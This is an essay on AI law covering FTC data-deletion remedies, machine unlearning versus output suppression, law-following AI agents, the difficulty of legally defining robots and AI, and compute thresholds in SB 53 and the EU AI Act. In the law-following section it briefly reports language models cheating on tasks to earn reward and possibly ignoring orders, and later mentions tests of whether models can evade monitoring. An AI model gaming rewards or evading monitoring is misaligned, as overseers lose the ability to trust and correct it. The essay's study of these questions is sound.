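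The FTC has since become more reluctant. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures". He kept all options open but said that a remedy had to solve the problem. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, because the case unduly burdened AI innovation. In *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, Hogan Lovells expects the change to matter most for products with both lawful and unlawful uses. Lemley and Casey had urged caution about the same kind of product, though nothing suggests that the FTC took the idea from them.

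### Can a model unlearn?

If deleting a whole model is too drastic, a court might order the company to remove only the part that causes the problem. In 2019 Lemley and Casey doubted that this would always be possible. Lemley returned to the question with a large group of computer scientists and lawyers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which examines techniques that are supposed to make a model forget. The paper distinguishes removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing certain outputs, two aims that people often confuse.

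Removing data from a trained model is difficult because the model does not store each fact in its own place, as a database does. The surest method is to delete the data and train a new model, which is often too expensive for the largest models. Some cheaper methods retrain only part of a system, but the developer usually has to plan for them before the original training, so a court cannot simply order them afterwards.

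Even removing data from a model perfectly may not produce the result the court wants. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him because its training data include photographs people took themselves, for example at Disney World. A model that was never trained on a patient's records may still infer the patient's illness from data about similar people and details that a user supplies.

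Suppression, by contrast, leaves the information in the model. A company can put a filter around a model to block pictures of Spider-Man, but the filter has to contain information about Spider-Man to recognize him. Users may find ways around the filter, and it may block lawful parodies. Both removal and suppression can change how a model deals with unrelated subjects.

Bogen and colleagues therefore support the doubts in *Remedies for Robots*, but they also make it easier to match an order to a wrong. If a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still produce something similar. If the model's output causes the harm, a court should order suppression and test how often it fails. An order to "unlearn" something that doesn't specify removal or suppression encourages the company to choose the cheaper one.

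Regulators may also disagree about suppression. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC has proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. If a court enforcing such a law ordered a company to change its model, the company might face a federal case for complying with the order.

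### Orders in ordinary language

Current language models can read an injunction in English and act on it. If asked about the order against cutting lumber, they can work out that the rotten tree is a reasonable exception, although no programmer listed it. *Remedies for Robots* is therefore out of date in saying that robots "can't directly obey court orders not written in computer code" and that machines lack common sense.

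*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds on abilities like these by proposing that developers design AI agents (systems that can do computer work as well as human experts) to obey human laws. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that before a government entrusts such agents with its powers, someone should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. A law-following agent could also refuse to help its owner evade an injunction, which no robot in the 2019 article could do.

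In the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an essay on the same idea, a commenter raised an early objection that an AI following human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so a separate duty to obey adds little. This argument works poorly for injunctions, which courts usually issue because the defendant prefers to do something else.

The technical objection is harder to answer. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether developers can reliably build legal obedience into an agent. A model may interpret an order correctly and still not follow it. Like the drone, language models sometimes find ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points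 to larger problems*. A court would still want to know how often they cheat and whether anyone would notice.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step, and specialists have not settled the question. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

Language models therefore change the difficulty that Lemley and Casey described but don't remove it. A rule in code will always operate, but only as written, whereas an instruction in English leaves room for sensible exceptions, which the model may misjudge, and the model may also ignore the instruction. A court may still prefer the rigid rule for a car that must stop at a junction. But an order in English is more practical for an agent that handles a company's correspondence, where nobody could list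 every exception, as long as someone checks what the agent does.

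## Defining robots and AI in law

*Remedies for Robots* proposes that courts limit what juries can award against robots and compare each robot with others of its type. To do either, a judge must first decide that the machine in the case is a robot. The article avoids this problem by using the word "robot" very broadly. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley address the problem directly and conclude that legislators should mostly stop trying to define the term.

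Casey and Lemley argue that nobody, expert or not, has offered a decent definition of robots or AI. The technology also keeps changing, which makes it harder to tell people from robots and robots from simpler machines. Even a careful definition is therefore likely to cover too much or too little, or to become irrelevant before long. They don't think better drafting would solve this, because there may be no right definition to find.

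### What the experts disagree about

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed experts and reviewed policy documents. They found that AI researchers prefer definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers compare systems with human thinking and behavior. Both approaches have problems. Comparing AI with human intelligence does little to define AI, because scholars disagree about human intelligence too. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, points out that definitions based on achieving goals exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goal, even though a safety law should cover such a car.

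A legal definition is possible even when experts disagree, because a law only needs a definition that works for its own purpose. Biologists disagree about what a species is, but governments still protect endangered species. The speed of technical change is a bigger problem for drafters than disagreement among experts.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more optimistic about saying what robots are. He argues that they have "essential qualities" that will raise legal questions the internet did not. Robots can do physical harm, they behave in ways their makers did not plan, and people respond to them as if they were social beings. Criminal law sometimes transfers an attacker's intent from the intended victim to the actual one. Calo thinks there is a case for doing the same when someone attacks a humanlike robot and accidentally injures a bystander, but not when someone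 accidentally injures a bystander while defacing a wall.

Jack Balkin of Yale Law School objects to the word "essential". He argues that the features of a technology that matter to law depend on how people use it, and change as people find new uses. He also does not distinguish sharply between robots and AI without a body, and suggests that the distinction may matter less as innovation proceeds. Language models support his view, since a chatbot can defame someone or help with a crime without having a body. Casey and Lemley are closer to Balkin than to Calo. Calo's qualities are still useful as reasons for treating a particular machine differently, even if they do not define a category.

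### Definitions that went wrong

In the 1980s Congress passed a computer crime statute to protect what it called "federal interest computers". Insurance Journal quotes Casey and Lemley as saying that "a surprisingly large number of refrigerators" now qualify. To avoid covering too much, the drafters excluded automated typewriters and pocket calculators. Nobody sold internet-connected refrigerators then, so the drafters did not exclude them. It is hard to say how much damage this did, since someone who breaks into a stranger's refrigerator over the internet has arguably done what the statute was meant to prevent. Insurance Journal worries that developers of new products will have to plan around rules written without those products in mind.

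California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts "are not the result of a person". Casey and Lemley think this is so broad that owning a phone might make someone a bot. A phone can suggest replies, publish posts on a schedule and share its owner's running times. For this law the warning seems exaggerated, because "substantially all" excludes most people who use such features, and the ban applies only to someone who intends to deceive. But language models have since created a different problem with the definition. A campaign volunteer can now ask one for a hundred posts and approve each with a tap, and it is unclear whether those posts are the result of a person.

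People also make the opposite mistake. TAP's *Mark Lemley Proposes We Embrace The Ineffable Nature of AI* (2019) quotes the article's account of an episode in which people thought real tweets were fake, and false news stories followed.

Rules about cars have the opposite problem of covering too little. Federal vehicle safety standards are written on the assumption that drivers are human, which Casey and Lemley say could soon keep the best drivers off the road. Some states required every car to have a driver, so companies testing self-driving cars had to put a person in the driver's seat. Other laws identify the driver by where someone sits, which may make a sleeping passenger responsible for a crash. None of these rules tried to define a robot, so declining to define robots would not have prevented the problem. The people who wrote them defined a driver and assumed, without noticing, that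 only a person could be one.

A definition can also become obsolete. Insurance Journal suggests that a legal definition of AI written ten years earlier would probably have missed the neural networks of 2019. Schuett disagrees. He considers flexibility the one clear strength of existing definitions, since some are decades old and still apply. Both can be right. A definition that lists today's techniques will become outdated when engineers invent new ones. A vaguer definition can last for decades, but it will also cover a program that plays chess.

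Two American attempts to regulate "automated decision systems" show the trade-off. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, focused on decisions rather than any technique. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal definitions of AI, note that such definitions needed no update after ChatGPT appeared, while drafters had to revise definitions based on capabilities. But New York City gave an AI task force a similarly broad subject in 2017. According to Carnegie Endowment (2022), a city agency argued that the task force's definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. The members spent much of their eighteen months on the question, and by the end they were trying only to define which systems the city should oversee.

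The harm from an overbroad definition depends on how the law uses it. The defense authorization act that Congress passed in 2018 includes a five-part definition of AI that covers, among other things, any artificial system that can "learn from experience". The military uses the definition to plan budgets and coordinate its agencies, so it does little harm if it includes a few programs that nobody would call intelligent. But a law that required a license for every AI system would impose a serious burden if it used the same definition.

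### Regulating what a machine does

Casey and Lemley's first recommendation is to regulate behavior wherever possible ("verbs, not nouns"). On the roads, for example, they say the law needs "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior", whoever or whatever is driving, so nobody needs to decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot.

Congress took a similar approach to ticket scalping. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 restricts attempts to get around the protections on ticket websites, such as puzzles meant to keep bots out, without defining a scalper's bot. The restriction therefore still applies if a scalper switches to a new kind of program or uses a room full of people to defeat the same protections.

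Schuett quotes Lemley and Casey's line about unsafe driving and develops it into a method: legislators should start from a risk and describe its causes, which may be a technique, a use or a capability. His example is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", meaning systems that learn from labeled examples. Naming the use makes the rule much narrower than one about AI in general, but naming the technique means it could still become obsolete. The rule would not apply if a police force bought a system trained in another way, even if that system had the same rate of false matches. Schuett admits that he doesn't know whether definitions based on techniques will last.

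Cavello and colleagues end their handbook with a chapter on when not to define AI, which parallels Casey and Lemley's argument. In it, Nicholas Garcia observes that discrimination, unsafe products and deception all existed before AI, and that laws can often address them directly. He also warns that neutral wording can still favor one technology over another. Early internet copyright law assumed that a central company could find and remove infringing material, so it suited large platforms and was a very poor fit for networks in which users swap files directly, although lawmakers had not meant to favor either.

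The advice is hard to reconcile with *Remedies for Robots*, which argues that courts should treat robots differently from people even when they cause the same injury. If so, a judge cannot choose a remedy from the behavior alone and must still decide whether a robot was responsible.

### Turing's Razor

For such situations, Casey and Lemley recommend deciding case by case, based on function, whether something counts as a robot. They call this Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who avoided defining machine intelligence and instead proposed judging a machine by whether its behavior could pass for a person's. Casey and Lemley adopt his general approach but not his test, which would be useless in most courtrooms because it requires a conversation and a self-driving car may not be able to hold one.

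In their third recommendation, on who should make the decision, Lemley and Casey offer six functional criteria and argue that courts can generally apply them better than legislators. They describe the result as an "I know it when I see it" judgment, a phrase Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court made famous in a 1964 obscenity case.

The Tesla that George McGee was driving in Key Largo is a hard case for any definition of a robot, because Autopilot was steering but McGee was supposed to be watching the road. One functional approach is to ask what each law is for. Lemley and Casey would limit punitive damages against robots because blame does not fit a machine's choices. But the jury in McGee's case was judging people at Tesla, so a judge could reasonably treat the car as an ordinary product for that rule. If another law required robots to keep a record of what they sensed before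 a crash, the car should count as a robot under that law, because Autopilot was controlling it and the records would help explain the accident.

The same car can be a robot under one law and not under another, and lawyers are used to such differences. In 1893 the Supreme Court held that a tomato was a vegetable for import duties, although it is botanically a fruit. The drawback is that Tesla would have to wait for a court to decide which laws applied.

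### Knowing the law in advance

Lawyers discuss this drawback as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules take effort to write but are easy to apply, while standards leave most of the work to whoever decides the case.

Suppose that it costs $2 million to research and pass a precise definition of a robot, and that each later dispute costs $10,000. A standard costs almost nothing to write, but each dispute costs $60,000 because the lawyers argue about what a robot is. Write F for the cost of making the rule, s for the cost of a dispute under the standard, r for its cost under the rule and n for the number of disputes. The rule is cheaper when

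n > F / (s − r) = 2,000,000 / 50,000 = 40

The definition needs a little over four disputes a year to be worthwhile if it lasts ten years, but more than twenty a year if new technology makes it useless after two. Casey and Lemley's preference for standards is therefore most convincing when disputes are rare and the technology is changing fast, and less convincing for a product that millions of people own.

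The calculation leaves out people who never go to court but need to know what the law requires of them. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court ruling that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". European law has a similar principle of legal certainty. This is a serious objection to using Turing's Razor in criminal law or in deciding who needs a license. It matters less when a victim sues for damages, since negligence already holds people to a standard of care that nobody can state exactly in advance.

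Courts are also slow, because they have to wait for someone to sue, usually after someone has been hurt. Two courts may disagree about the same product. Schuett argues that judges would eventually have to develop their own definition, as precise and fair as a legislature's should be, so the problem would only pass from legislatures to courts. He adds that the preference for courts is partly a matter of legal tradition, and that scholars from civil law countries like his own tend to favor definitions in statutes. He may underrate the advantage judges have in ruling on a machine that exists, with evidence of what it did, while legislators have to anticipate machines that nobody has built.

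A company that must register a system or test it before release has to know that the duty applies before any case reaches a judge. Schuett's method helps here because a law can require tests for any system that approves loans or steers a car. Casey and Lemley also accept that some laws will need a definition. Their fourth recommendation is to make it as short-lived and contingent as possible, and to have regulators write it rather than legislators, who take longer to change their minds.

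Leaving definitions to agencies has become harder in the United States. For forty years, courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The Court accepted that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so Cavello and colleagues go too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. But Congress now has to grant that power expressly, and an agency that revises an old definition on its own initiative is more likely to lose in court.

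### The European definition

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined AI as software that generated outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by humans and was developed using a technique listed in an annex. A second annex listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Schuett, who revised his paper after the proposal came out, called the term AI an "empty shell" because the two annexes almost entirely determined which systems the rules covered. He also objected that the proposal would treat a recruiting tool based on simple statistics the same as one based on machine learning.

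*AI as a challenge for legal regulation* (2023) mentions proposed amendments that would have deleted the list of techniques, and the Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 has no such list. The final definition follows one from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its main criterion is whether a machine-based system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The 2021 proposal had not dealt with general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so legislators also had to add rules for them.

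In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines interpreting the definition. They exclude ordinary spreadsheet software, an issue that had taken up some of the New York task force's time. The Commission also explains that no complete list of AI systems is possible and that each system needs its own assessment. This approach resembles Turing's Razor, except that companies and regulators make the assessment before any court does.

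The EU AI Act supports Casey and Lemley's prediction that definitions of AI become outdated quickly, since the Act's definition changed before the Act became law. It gives less support to their advice to avoid definitions. A vague definition does limited harm here because most of the Act's heavier duties depend on how a company uses a system. If a system barely counts as AI and has no risky use, the company has little to comply with.

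### Counting operations

California's SB 53, a safety law passed in 2025, takes a different approach. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, or steps of arithmetic. This avoids the objection about notice because a company can estimate the number before it starts training. Nobody has to ask whether the model thinks like a human, either. But the number measures the computation used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

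In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there thinks the strongest Claude models may still have used more. So a threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably catches some of the most capable models, but it misses others that a law on frontier models was meant to cover.

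The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. Suppose that a certain level of ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After two years it takes

4 × 10²⁶ / 2² = 10²⁶

and any further improvement takes it below California's line, although the model is exactly as dangerous as before.

Anthropic wants to lower the training compute threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish described 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point and said that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objects that a draft federal bill with the lower threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall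 St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Both complaints may be correct, because the higher threshold misses capable models and more small companies will cross the lower one as computing gets cheaper.

Casey and Lemley's advice about short-lived definitions fits this dispute well. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, but the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Casey and Lemley suggest. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", lets the developer argue otherwise, and allows the Commission to change the threshold.

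Kaplan would rely on tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors. These tests measure function, but a company can run them only once the model exists. A low threshold could determine which models a company must test, and the results could determine its further duties. A startup whose harmless model crossed the threshold would have to pay for little more than the tests.

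### Who has taken up the article

The column in Insurance Journal also appeared at Bloomberg, and TAP, a technology policy website, recommended both the column and the article. Among later works on the scope of AI regulation, Schuett's makes the clearest use of the article. He cites it for the claim that a single definition of AI is not feasible, for the argument that courts may be better placed than legislators to develop one, and for combining several elements in a definition. He doubts that leaving the definition to courts would resolve the term's vagueness, but he does not argue against doing so. He also concludes that legislators should not use the term AI to decide what a law covers, which is close to the article's conclusion.
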